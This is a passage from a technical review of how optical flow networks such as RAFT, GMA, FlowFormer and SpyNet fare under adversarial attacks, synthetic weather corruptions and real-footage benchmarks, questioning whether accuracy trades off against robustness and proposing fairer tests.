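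A second doubt about the ranking is that a zero target limits a network's score to the average size of its clean flow. Judging by the results for universal patterns, SpyNet's clean flow on KITTI averages only about 14 to 16 pixels, so even a perfect attack would give it a lower score than RAFT's. The share of the motion that PCFA removes is a fairer measure. Frame-specific patterns leave SpyNet with 4.54 pixels of motion, so they remove about 70%. The same estimate gives about 80% for PWC-Net, 85% for FlowNet2 and 88% for GMA, and RAFT's measured share is also 88%. The order matches the original ranking, but the gap between SpyNet and RAFT is narrower than it is in pixels.

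### PCFA and snow on the same six networks

For *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss and colleagues ran two norm-bounded attacks and their snow attack on the full Sintel training set. PCFA and I-FGSM both had a bound of 0.005, and I-FGSM took 25 steps. The robustness scores, in pixels, were:

| Network | I-FGSM | PCFA | Adversarial snow | Snow score divided by PCFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 7.58 | 11.77 | 16.83 | 1.43 |
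| FlowNetCRobust | 13.69 | 13.82 | 16.28 | 1.18 |
| SpyNet | 5.07 | 7.83 | 9.94 | 1.27 |
| RAFT | 11.07 | 12.96 | 10.32 | 0.80 |
| GMA | 11.40 | 12.83 | 9.85 | 0.77 |
| FlowFormer | 12.35 | 14.68 | 7.10 | 0.48 |

Only two of the six rows in the PCFA column, FlowFormer and FlowNetCRobust, are new tests of the trade-off, so the column confirms it less strongly than it appears to. The other four could hardly have contradicted it, because Schmalfuss and colleagues chose RAFT, GMA, FlowNet2 and SpyNet for being accurate and fragile, average on both counts, or inaccurate and robust in the earlier ranking. FlowFormer fits the trade-off, since it is highly accurate and the most fragile under PCFA. FlowNetCRobust doesn't, because it is in the less accurate group, yet PCFA changes its flow more than RAFT's or GMA's. Its resistance to patches doesn't carry over to any of the three attacks.

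The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also looks steeper under I-FGSM than under PCFA. I-FGSM moves RAFT's flow 2.2 times as far as SpyNet's, while PCFA moves it 1.7 times as far. On FlowNet2 and SpyNet, I-FGSM moves the flow only about 65% as far as PCFA does, compared with at least 84% on the other four networks. Testing only with a quick signed-gradient attack would therefore overestimate the robustness of FlowNet2 and SpyNet in particular.

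### How much of a reversal?

Schmalfuss and colleagues report that RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer suffer most from norm-bounded attacks but, to the researchers' surprise, withstand adversarial snow best. They report the opposite pattern for lower-quality networks such as FlowNet2 and SpyNet.

A rank correlation compares how two attacks order the networks. It equals 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are exactly reversed. For PCFA and snow, it is −0.31, but random orderings of six networks give a value this low or lower more than a quarter of the time. The negative sign also depends on FlowFormer, which goes from last place under PCFA to first under snow, and FlowNet2, which goes from second to last. Without these two networks, the correlation is 0.8.

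SpyNet is the clearest exception to the claimed reversal. It is the most robust network under PCFA, and under snow it still scores slightly better than RAFT (9.94 against 10.32) and almost the same as GMA. On the 115-pair subset, SpyNet also scores better than RAFT under adversarial rain and sparks.

The ratios in the last column of the table support a narrower claim, that accurate networks seem to cope better with snow than expected from their PCFA scores. Snow changes the flow more than PCFA does for the three less accurate networks, and less than PCFA does for the three accurate ones. The size of the ratios depends on arbitrary settings, since more snowflakes would raise them all and a looser PCFA bound would probably lower them, but the two groups don't overlap.

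Most of this advantage appears to come from the snow itself rather than from optimizing it. Random snow alone moves FlowNet2's flow more than twice as far as RAFT's, while optimizing the flakes adds similar amounts, 4.88 pixels for FlowNet2 and 5.29 for RAFT. Across the six networks, the PCFA ranking correlates at −0.49 with the random-snow scores but at +0.37 with the increase from optimization. Six networks are too few to draw firm conclusions from either correlation, and the increase is only a lower limit on how far the optimizer moved the flow. Still, these figures are no evidence that networks fragile under PCFA are harder to attack by moving snowflakes.

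Differences in training data also make the comparison uncertain. RAFT, GMA, FlowFormer and FlowNetCRobust used weights trained on Sintel, and the attacks ran on Sintel's training frames. The weights for FlowNet2 and SpyNet came from reimplementations, and the supplement doesn't specify their training data. In the repository that supplied FlowNet2, Bauer and colleagues list only weights that had not been trained on Sintel. All three accurate networks had therefore been trained on the attacked scenes, and FlowNet2 probably hadn't. Training on a scene might make it easier for a network to recover the motion there through falling snow. Attacking RAFT with snow before and after its training on Sintel would show how large this effect is.

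### Do detailed networks keep the snow local?

Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute the accurate networks' better scores under snow to the detail in their flow fields. RAFT and FlowFormer, for example, show small circles of motion for single flakes. FlowNet2, FlowNetCRobust and SpyNet produce coarser fields, which the researchers say spread the flakes' motion over larger areas.

This is a plausible account of random snow. If a network spreads one flake's motion over an area ten times the size of the flake, it turns a small, correct deviation into a large, mostly wrong one. However, the evidence consists of example images, and SpyNet is a problem for the explanation because its flow fields have little detail, yet its score under adversarial snow is close to those of RAFT and GMA. This may be because many small flakes disappear when SpyNet shrinks the frames at the start of its pyramid, which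 would leave less false motion to spread.

The explanation works less well once the attack optimizes the flakes. In the 2022 experiments, optimized snow reduced the average length of GMA's flow vectors from 12.25 to 4.42 pixels. An average over the whole image can't fall that far unless the background flow shrinks too. The damage was therefore no longer limited to the flakes, even though GMA is one of the accurate networks.

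The renderer stores the position and size of every flake, so a tester could check this explanation directly by measuring the distance between clean and attacked predictions separately for pixels covered by flakes and for the rest of the image. If the explanation is right, random snow should change RAFT's flow mainly in the covered pixels and FlowNet2's mainly in the uncovered ones. Adversarial snow would probably change both networks' flow in the uncovered pixels. The size of that change would be a better robustness score for both networks, because it wouldn't penalize them for tracking a snowflake correctly.

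### A larger benchmark

Five or six networks are too few to establish a general trade-off. *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 checkpoints on three datasets, with nine adversarial attacks and 23 common image corruptions, such as noise and blur. It reports that the methods with the best scores on standard benchmarks consistently lack reliability and the ability to generalize.

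The finding that the most accurate networks lack reliability is weaker than a trade-off, because it would hold even if every network did badly under attack. A trade-off would require the less accurate networks to do better, as SpyNet did in 2022. The number of checkpoints also overstates the number of independent designs, because one architecture can supply a checkpoint from each stage of its training.

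"Unreliable" also has no fixed meaning for a method that outputs vectors. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox tested common corruptions at various severities and called all their networks robust against most of them. Two teams could disagree about whether the same increase in error is serious, so this finding may not contradict the conclusion in *FlowBench*, even though it sounds like the opposite.

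### Effective robustness

Bauer and colleagues studied how well a network's accuracy holds up on footage unlike its training data, which is a different kind of robustness. They compared 20 variants of 13 architectures, all trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, on six datasets not used in training (Sintel, KITTI, HD1K, Driving, VIPER and Spring).

They measured accuracy with the weighted area under the curve (WAUC), a score that combines the shares of pixels within 100 different error thresholds:

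$$\mathrm{WAUC}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100}w_k\,\mathrm{IR}_{k/20}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100}w_k},\qquad w_k=1-\frac{k-1}{100}$$

$\mathrm{IR}_{k/20}$ is the share of pixels with an error of at most *k*/20 pixels. The thresholds run from 0.05 to 5 pixels, and the strictest ones get the most weight. A pixel contributes 1 to the average if it has no error, 0.66 if its error is one pixel, 0.17 if its error is three pixels, and 0 if its error is above five pixels. A few huge errors therefore can't dominate WAUC, as they can the average endpoint error.

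Networks that are accurate on FlyingThings3D also tend to be accurate on new datasets, so a high score on KITTI alone doesn't show that a network generalizes well. Bauer and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that predicts the accuracy on a new dataset from the accuracy on held-out FlyingThings3D scenes:

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

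Here expit is the inverse of logit, and *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each new dataset. Effective robustness is the network's actual accuracy minus this prediction. For KITTI, *a* is 0.741 and *b* is −0.507. RAFT's accuracy on FlyingThings3D is 0.788, which has a logit of 1.31. The formula gives 0.741 × 1.31 − 0.507 = 0.466, and converting this back gives an expected accuracy of 61.4%. RAFT actually achieves 63.3%, so it generalizes almost two percentage points better than expected. The published scores for RAFT and some other networks are:

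| Network | WAUC on FlyingThings3D, % | WAUC on KITTI, % | Effective robustness on KITTI, points | Average over six datasets, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 69.14 | 53.56 | +1.29 | +2.66 |
| GMA | 78.44 | 61.40 | +0.33 | +0.96 |
| RAFT | 78.80 | 63.30 | +1.84 | +1.69 |
| MemFlow | 83.52 | 65.59 | −1.14 | +0.15 |
| GMFlow+ | 84.22 | 66.31 | −1.26 | −2.59 |
| SEA-RAFT (M) | 85.39 | 67.39 | −1.64 | −0.68 |
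| MS-RAFT+ | 86.21 | 71.50 | +1.41 | +0.78 |

MemFlow is derived from RAFT and can store information from earlier frames, although Bauer and colleagues gave it only two frames at a time. MS-RAFT+ is a version of RAFT that works at several image scales.

A network with a negative score can still do well on new data. SEA-RAFT is more accurate than RAFT on KITTI, but by less than its lead on FlyingThings3D would predict. FlowNet2 has the highest average effective robustness of all 20 variants but the lowest KITTI accuracy in the table. Bauer and colleagues warn that a network can raise this score by doing worse on familiar data, and recommend reporting plain accuracy alongside it.

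They also conclude that the ability of flow networks to generalize has declined steadily in recent years, but this is true only relative to the fitted curve. Newer networks are generally more accurate on unfamiliar data than older ones. Accuracy on KITTI without KITTI training rose from 53.56% for FlowNet2, published in 2017, to 71.90% for CCMR+, published in 2024. Over the same period, the average margin over the curve's prediction shrank from 2.66 points for FlowNet2 to 0.40 for CCMR+.

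### Which design choices help?

Model size doesn't predict effective robustness. RPKNet has the fewest weights in the comparison (2.8 million) and FlowNet2 has the most (162.5 million), yet both average well above zero.

The attention mechanism, which lets a network combine information from distant parts of the image, seems to be a disadvantage. In three pairs of networks that differ mainly in whether they use attention, adding it lowers the average effective robustness from 1.69 in RAFT to 0.96 in GMA, from 1.16 to 0.49 between two versions of MatchFlow, and from 0.78 in MS-RAFT+ to 0.40 in CCMR+. Bauer and colleagues suggest that attention may let distant details interfere with a network's predictions, or that it may need more training data. They find that larger convolution kernels and using several image scales tend to help.

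The pairs are better evidence than a ranking of unrelated networks, but the differences are small compared with those that training alone can produce. To check how stable the measure is, Bauer and colleagues trained RAFT more than 50 times on FlyingThings3D, with different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps. They report that checkpoints of similar accuracy vary little, and conclude that the official RAFT's score isn't due to chance in training.

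Their KITTI formula gives two checkpoints with the same architecture and data effective robustness scores that differ by 3.7 points, more than twice the difference between RAFT and GMA on KITTI. One run, with 25,000 steps and a batch size of 12, reaches 77.09% on FlyingThings3D and 62.57% on KITTI, for a score of +2.9. The other, with 600,000 steps and a batch size of 1, reaches 81.38% and 63.47%, for a score of −0.8. These are extreme cases from a deliberately varied set, and two networks developed by the same recipe would vary less. But different architectures are often trained on different schedules, so a gap of a point or two on one dataset can't safely be attributed to the architecture.

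### Does PCFA vulnerability predict poor generalization?

Bauer and colleagues also attack their networks with PCFA on KITTI, using a zero target. This extends the 2022 test to recent designs such as SEA-RAFT, MemFlow and GMFlow+. In *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, they plot each network's vulnerability against its effective robustness on KITTI and find "no notable correlation". They contrast this with the clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the PCFA work.

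The two findings don't conflict. Effective robustness is the part of a network's performance that its accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict, so, as Bauer and colleagues point out, it is uncorrelated with that accuracy by construction. Even if vulnerability to PCFA depended entirely on accuracy, a plot of vulnerability against effective robustness would show no trend, just as it would if there were no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

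In the plot, PCFA scores don't predict whether a network will generalize better than expected to KITTI, so the two tests aren't interchangeable. Resistance to ordinary corruptions is a slightly better predictor. Bauer and colleagues took the median score over 19 corruptions (16 from *RobustSpring* and three kinds of random weather) and found that it correlated weakly with effective robustness, with several exceptions.

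Testing whether the trade-off holds for recent networks would require plotting their vulnerability to PCFA against their accuracy on unperturbed images. Bauer and colleagues have already measured both on KITTI.

### Setting up a fair comparison

KITTI's training frames suit this test well if the checkpoints come from the FlyingThings3D stage. The frames have ground truth, and none of the networks has trained on them, so a tester can measure accuracy and robustness with the same weights on the same images. The comparison should note that SEA-RAFT was also trained on TartanAir, another synthetic dataset. For each network, the tester would record the error against ground truth before and after the attack, the robustness score and the average length of the clean flow. Running PCFA on twenty networks would take about 60 hours on one graphics card, assuming each takes about three hours, as estimated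 earlier for RAFT.

The tester also has to fix the number of refinement steps. The medium and large versions of SEA-RAFT have identical weights, but the medium version refines its flow estimate four times and the large one twelve times. The extra steps lower the error on KITTI from 4.32 to 3.76 pixels but double the error on Spring, from 1.73 to 3.45. The number of steps could change robustness just as much. Within one family of networks, the tester should give every network the same number. But a step in SEA-RAFT isn't equivalent to one in FlowFormer, so across families it makes more sense to use each developer's default and then repeat the attack with a few other settings. In each test, the clean prediction, the attack and the final evaluation all have to use the same number of steps.

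Resolution affects the scores. Halving the width and height of the frames halves the length of every flow vector in pixels, so an attack that erases all motion would score half as much. If a network needs smaller frames to fit into memory, the tester should run the others at that size too. The tester should also scale colors as they were scaled in each network's training, because a mismatch can make a network look far more fragile than it is.

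The tester should attack all networks under the same norm and bound. Because a zero target puts a ceiling on the scores, the tester should also divide each score by the average length of the clean flow and repeat the comparison at one or two tighter bounds, such as 0.001 or 0.0005, where the networks' scores can differ more.

Even a comparison like this would not separate the effects of architecture, publication date and training schedule. A set of RAFT checkpoints like the one Bauer and colleagues trained would separate them better, because the architecture and training data are constant while the accuracy varies. If the more accurate checkpoints were also easier to attack, that would be much stronger evidence for a trade-off than another ranking of different designs. However, nearly all of these checkpoints score between 77% and 81.4% on FlyingThings3D, so the test could miss a trade-off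 that appears only over larger differences in accuracy.

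## Whether benchmark scores predict failures in real footage

Anyone who wants to run a flow network on a drone or a car needs to know how often and how badly it will fail there. Attack scores don't measure this, as the attacks' designers largely concede. Schmalfuss and colleagues write that PCFA puts "destructivity over applicability as a real-world attack", since it adds its changes directly to the input frames. A year later, Schmalfuss and colleagues doubted that such attacks reflect robustness in the real world, where disturbances more often take the form of weather. They also call it "clearly impossible" to manipulate real weather. Whether anyone can carry out an attack in practice is a separate question. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a physical attack that uses infrared light.

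### Neither a guarantee nor a failure rate

A worst-case score would be most useful as a guarantee. If no snowfall could shift the flow by more than 2 pixels, an engineer could design a collision-warning system to tolerate that error. Attacks can't provide this guarantee because their scores are only lower bounds on the worst case.

Nor do they provide a failure rate, which depends on how common each condition *c* is:

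$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c)$$

An optimizer might find a failure in both network A and network B and give them the same score, even if A fails on one snowy frame pair in a thousand and B on one in ten million. A camera recording ten frames per second captures about 36,000 pairs an hour, so in steady snow A would fail about 36 times an hour and B about once in 280 hours.

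A tester could estimate how rare the optimized snowfalls are. After an attack, they could shift every flake at random by about as much as the optimizer moved it, score the result, and repeat many times. If the score drops back to the level for random snow, the damage depends on a precise arrangement of flakes that natural snow would almost never produce. If most of the damage remains, many similar snowfalls are harmful too, and the attack is more relevant to real use.

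### Twenty corruptions of Spring

Random corruptions come closer to what a camera encounters. *RobustSpring*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, is the most thorough benchmark of this kind for flow networks. It applies 20 corruptions to the 2,000 test frames of Spring, which makes 40,000 frames. (The advertised figure of 20,000 images counts stereo pairs.) The corruptions fall into five families:

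- color: brightness, contrast, saturation
- blur: defocus, Gaussian, glass, motion, zoom
- noise: Gaussian, impulse, speckle, shot
- quality: pixelation, JPEG compression, elastic distortion
- weather: spatter, frost, snow, rain, fog

Sixteen of the corruptions are consistent in at least one respect. Frost keeps a coherent pattern on one camera from frame to frame, a brightness change affects both stereo cameras equally, and snow, rain and fog follow the depth of the scene. The four kinds of noise vary independently from image to image, as noise in a real sensor does.

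*RobustSpring* tests each of its 20 corruptions at a single severity, because one scene-flow model's raw output on all of them fills 2.1 terabytes. Most corruptions are set to about the same structural similarity as the benchmark's snow, rain and fog (0.7), but noise is set to 0.2, since it affects this measure more than blur does. Users upload only 0.05% of their results, and the average scores from this sample are within 0.01 pixels of those from the full data.

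Like the robustness score for PCFA, the benchmark's score needs no ground truth. The team derives it from the Lipschitz ratio but drops the denominator, arguing that all corruptions change the frames by a similar amount. The amounts are similar when measured by structural similarity, but not when measured by color values. The brightness corruption adds 0.39 to every value, while the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115. Yet RAFT's flow changes by 0.92 pixels under the brightness corruption and 7.43 under the noise, so dividing by the size of the color change would make noise look even worse. Dropping the denominator does not affect comparisons between networks under the same corruption.

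### Which network leads depends on the corruption

These are some of the robustness scores for the nine flow networks, in pixels. The "without rain and snow" row is calculated from the published scores for the other 18 corruptions.

| | SEA-RAFT | GMFlow | MS-RAFT+ | FlowFormer | GMA | SpyNet | RAFT | FlowNet2 | PWC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 2.72 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.04 |
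| Defocus blur | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.49 | 4.70 | 5.70 | 6.56 | 2.81 | 2.22 | 7.43 | 1.33 | 2.79 |
| JPEG | 4.02 | 3.32 | 2.09 | 2.89 | 1.92 | 2.95 | 3.19 | 2.56 | 2.88 |
| Fog | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 5.20 | 1.97 | 1.74 | 16.84 |
| Frost | 7.60 | 8.20 | 7.38 | 8.18 | 8.13 | 6.97 | 8.37 | 7.22 | 8.27 |
| Rain | 16.73 | 8.60 | 19.99 | 11.13 | 33.00 | 18.20 | 42.41 | 63.71 | 40.18 |
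| Snow | 8.54 | 3.60 | 4.69 | 7.92 | 5.30 | 12.08 | 7.16 | 39.79 | 39.73 |
| Average of all 20 | 2.96 | 2.98 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 4.03 | 4.29 | 5.64 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average without rain and snow | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

SEA-RAFT has the lowest (best) score under nine of the 20 corruptions, but the highest under JPEG compression. GMFlow scores best under contrast, fog, rain and snow, and FlowNet2 under three of the four kinds of noise. GMA scores best under zoom blur and JPEG compression, and SpyNet under frost and spatter.

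Rain and snow dominate the average, and without them FlowNet2 rises from eighth place to second. For indoor footage, the noise, blur and compression scores are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking. The purpose of the footage also matters. *RobustSpring* points out that rain is a nuisance for a self-driving car but may be part of the scene for a film editor.

SEA-RAFT may have ranked first partly because of its training. The team states that it fine-tuned none of the networks on Spring, but its list of checkpoints includes a Spring checkpoint for SEA-RAFT. The network's clean error of 0.36 pixels, the lowest of the nine, would be consistent with fine-tuning on Spring. If the list is right, SEA-RAFT had an advantage over the other networks on these scenes.

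The rain scores also show that results from one synthetic test may be a poor guide to results from another. With the random rain in *Distracting Downpour*, RAFT was more robust than SpyNet on both Sintel and KITTI. Here RAFT is less robust, with a score more than twice SpyNet's, although the renderer is a revised version of the same one. RAFT still does better on the share of pixels whose flow changes by more than 1 pixel, with 39% against SpyNet's 69%. Its prediction is nearly unchanged over most of the image but off by more than 100 pixels, on average, in the rest. The better network for this rain depends on whether the user can tolerate very large errors in part of the image.

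### Is the damage limited to the raindrops?

*RobustSpring* tested how much of the rain score could come from correctly tracked raindrops by recomputing the score without the pixels that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image. The score changed by at most 5%. Snow altered about 60% of the pixels, and leaving those out lowered the score by up to 25%. The rankings stayed stable in both cases.

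The team concludes that the scores come mainly from the surroundings of the particles. If the score is an average over the remaining pixels, its stability in rain means instead that the flow changed by about the same amount in altered and unaltered pixels. The altered pixels would then still account for about 90% of the total. Either way, correct tracking of the particles can't explain most of the score, because the flow also changes where no rain fell.

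The same result is evidence against the idea that an accurate network's errors stay close to the particles. If RAFT's errors did stay close to them in heavy rain, its score should drop sharply once the tester leaves out the rainy pixels.

### Twenty noisy frames from KITTI

*RobustSpring* says its results translate to real-world performance, and supports this with one experiment on noise. It estimates the noise in KITTI's 200 training frames and selects the noisiest 20. These frames have no clean versions, which a robustness score would require. The paper instead subtracts each network's error on the other frames from its error on the noisy ones, and divides the difference by the error on clean data. A network with an error of 1 pixel on ordinary frames and 1.5 on noisy ones would get a relative score of 0.5.

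The networks that were relatively robust to noise on Spring also tended to do well on the noisy KITTI frames. FlowFormer was the exception: it did better on KITTI than expected from its Spring score. The team suspects that it had memorized KITTI frames during training. But the Sintel checkpoints listed for RAFT and GMA in this benchmark are normally trained on the same mixture of datasets, including KITTI, so exposure to KITTI alone doesn't explain why only FlowFormer stands out.

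The experiment has bigger problems. It compares different scenes, so a network could do worse on the noisy frames because the traffic was faster or the light was poorer. Ten of the 20 frames are numbered consecutively, from 60 to 69, and may well show the same stretch of road. The noise is also mild, with estimates from 2.41 to 3.54, presumably in levels out of 255, whereas the benchmark's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 29. The experiment also covers none of the other 16 corruptions, which include rain and snow and determine the overall ranking. At most, it supports using noise scores to choose a network for noisy footage.

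A cleaner test would film a scene twice with a camera on a motorized rail, once in good light and once in dim light with the sensor's gain turned up. The true motion would be the same in both recordings, so the tester could compute the robustness score directly.

### Synthetic corruptions on real footage

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) artificially corrupt real footage. They apply 20 corruptions to KITTI frames and 24 to five sequences from GoPro, a dataset of everyday video, each at five severities. On KITTI, they report how much the error against ground truth rises. GoPro has no ground truth, so there they report the distance between predictions on clean and corrupted frames.

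Two of the corruptions overexpose or underexpose one of the two frames, as a camera might when it leaves a tunnel. On KITTI, overexposure raises RAFT's error from 4.29 to 6.74 pixels, while underexposure raises it only to 4.34. Frost raises it to 27.75. GMA has a slightly lower error than RAFT on the clean frames (4.19 pixels) but a slightly higher average error on the corrupted ones (9.97 against 9.54).

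On KITTI, corruption increases the error of Farnebäck's classical method from 2003 by an average of 2.4 pixels, compared with 5.25 for RAFT. But the Farnebäck method's average error under corruption is 28 pixels, so RAFT is still far more useful.

Real backgrounds don't make the corruptions realistic. Yi and colleagues caution that they can't match the severity of most corruptions to how often those corruptions occur in practice, so they can't fairly compare the harm done by frost and fog, for example. An average over such corruptions doesn't estimate the failure rate in real footage, because it weights rare and common corruptions equally.

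### Hand-marked points in real video

Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026), in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, tested networks on real footage without adding anything to it. Their study, from July 2026, uses 8,204 frame pairs from three sources:

| Source | Frame pairs | Where the ground truth comes from |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFactor, filmed for the study | 1,000 | Five hand-marked points per pair; zero flow everywhere in the static lighting scenes |
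| TAP-Flow, from 30 existing videos | 3,757 | Hand-tracked points visible in both frames, three to six frames apart |
| Slow Flow | 3,447 | Dense flow reconstructed from high-speed video, where motion between frames is small and almost linear |

FlowFactor has four categories: large displacements, occlusions, repetitive textures and changes in lighting. To check the markings, five other people marked 100 of the points again, and their marks were 0.58 pixels from the originals on average. Five points per pair seem to be enough for ranking networks. When the team ranked them on two separate sets of five points from the same scenes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.95. However, the annotators chose points that were easy to recognize, such as edges and bright spots, so plain walls and dark shadows, where universal perturbations do the most damage, hardly affect the scores.

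The team used checkpoints trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, and measured the share of points that miss KITTI's tolerance of 3 pixels or 5%. The overall ranking has 37 networks and variants. These seven include most of the networks discussed so far, with their errors on two standard benchmarks for comparison:

| Network | KITTI, % missed | Sintel final, error in pixels | FlowFactor, % missed | Slow Flow, % missed | TAP-Flow, % missed | Average rank on real footage |
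|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPKNet | 13.0 | 2.45 | 14.4 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| FlowFormer | 15.0 | 2.34 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 34.9 | 7.0 |
| GMA | 16.5 | 2.75 | 17.7 | 28.9 | 36.1 | 15.3 |
| RAFT | 17.0 | 2.69 | 16.6 | 29.4 | 33.4 | 15.3 |
| FlowNet2 | 30.5 | 3.64 | 33.4 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 22.3 |
| SEA-RAFT (M) | 13.9 | 3.85 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| PWC-Net | 33.0 | 4.06 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 44.8 | 32.7 |

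Even RPKNet, which has the best average rank of the 37 networks, misses nearly a third of the points in TAP-Flow. These networks fail on ordinary video with large motions, without any attack.

Across all the networks, Reijalt and colleagues found that lower errors on KITTI, Sintel and Spring go with lower errors on real footage. Among networks that beat RAFT on these benchmarks, the trend flattens or reverses. For example, WAFT has the lowest error on Sintel's final pass (2.17 pixels, compared with 2.90 for RapidFlow) but ranks slightly behind RapidFlow on real footage.

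The conclusion that current benchmarks "do not measure real-world accuracy" is too strong. The benchmarks do separate weak networks from good ones, and a flat trend among the best is partly expected, because any correlation weakens when the networks differ less. The main example of a network that does well on benchmarks and badly on real footage is SEA-RAFT, which beats RAFT on KITTI. But its error on Sintel's final pass is 43% higher than RAFT's, which was a warning to anyone who checked both benchmarks. The seven networks rank almost the same on Sintel as on real footage.

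SEA-RAFT is also the best example of how a synthetic corruption can miss the real problem. It has the lowest score of the nine networks under the brightness corruption in *RobustSpring*, yet when the lighting changes in FlowFactor's static scenes, it wrongly predicts motion at 17.7% of points, compared with 6.9% for RAFT. The checkpoints differ, which may explain part of this, but the tests differ more. The corruption in *RobustSpring* brightens both frames equally, so a point still looks the same in each. In FlowFactor, the light changes between frames, which breaks the assumption that a point keeps its brightness.

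### Do low attack scores go with fewer failures?

None of these studies compares attack scores with errors on real footage, but four networks appear in the weather tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues, in *RobustSpring*, and in the real-footage tests by Reijalt and colleagues. PCFA and adversarial snow ran on Sintel's training frames:

| Network | PCFA score | Adversarial snow score | Average *RobustSpring* score | Average rank on real footage |
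|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer | 14.68 | 7.10 | 3.77 | 7.0 |
| GMA | 12.83 | 9.85 | 4.03 | 15.3 |
| RAFT | 12.96 | 10.32 | 5.64 | 15.3 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.77 | 16.83 | 7.01 | 22.3 |

The networks that withstand adversarial snow better also rank better on real footage. The pattern is reversed for PCFA, where a lower score means a more robust network. FlowNet2 has the lowest PCFA score and the worst rank on real footage, while FlowFormer has the highest score and the best rank. Accuracy alone could explain both patterns, because accurate networks tend to do better under adversarial snow and worse under PCFA. Four networks are also weak evidence, since a random order would fit the real-footage ranks as well as the snow scores do one time in twelve, given the tie between GMA and RAFT. The real footage has no category for rain, snow or fog, so it can't show whether the snow score predicts failures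 in real snow.

The best argument that PCFA scores predict failures in real footage concerns noise. Five networks have both a PCFA score and noise scores in *RobustSpring*, and the two rankings are similar (rank correlation 0.8). SpyNet and FlowNet2 do best on both, and RAFT and FlowFormer do worst. If noise scores also predict errors on noisy real footage, a low PCFA score might be a sign that a network copes well with a poor sensor. But two random rankings of five networks would agree at least this closely one time in fifteen, and the link between noise scores and real errors rests on the 20 KITTI frames, where FlowFormer was the exception. FlowFormer also has the highest PCFA score, so the argument fails for the network it most clearly predicts will do badly.

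A better test would take little new work. Bauer and colleagues have already run PCFA on KITTI with many of the networks that Reijalt and colleagues tested, at the same stage of training. Someone could check whether the PCFA scores predict errors on the real footage after controlling for each network's accuracy on clean benchmark frames. If they don't, a low PCFA score gives users no extra reason to expect fewer failures.

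Testing the snow score would require new footage. A team could film the same streets in dry weather and in snow, mark five points per frame pair on buildings and vehicles, and count how many each network misses in each condition. It could then compute each network's snow score by rendering adversarial snow into the dry frames, and check whether the networks with the highest scores lose the most accuracy in real snow.
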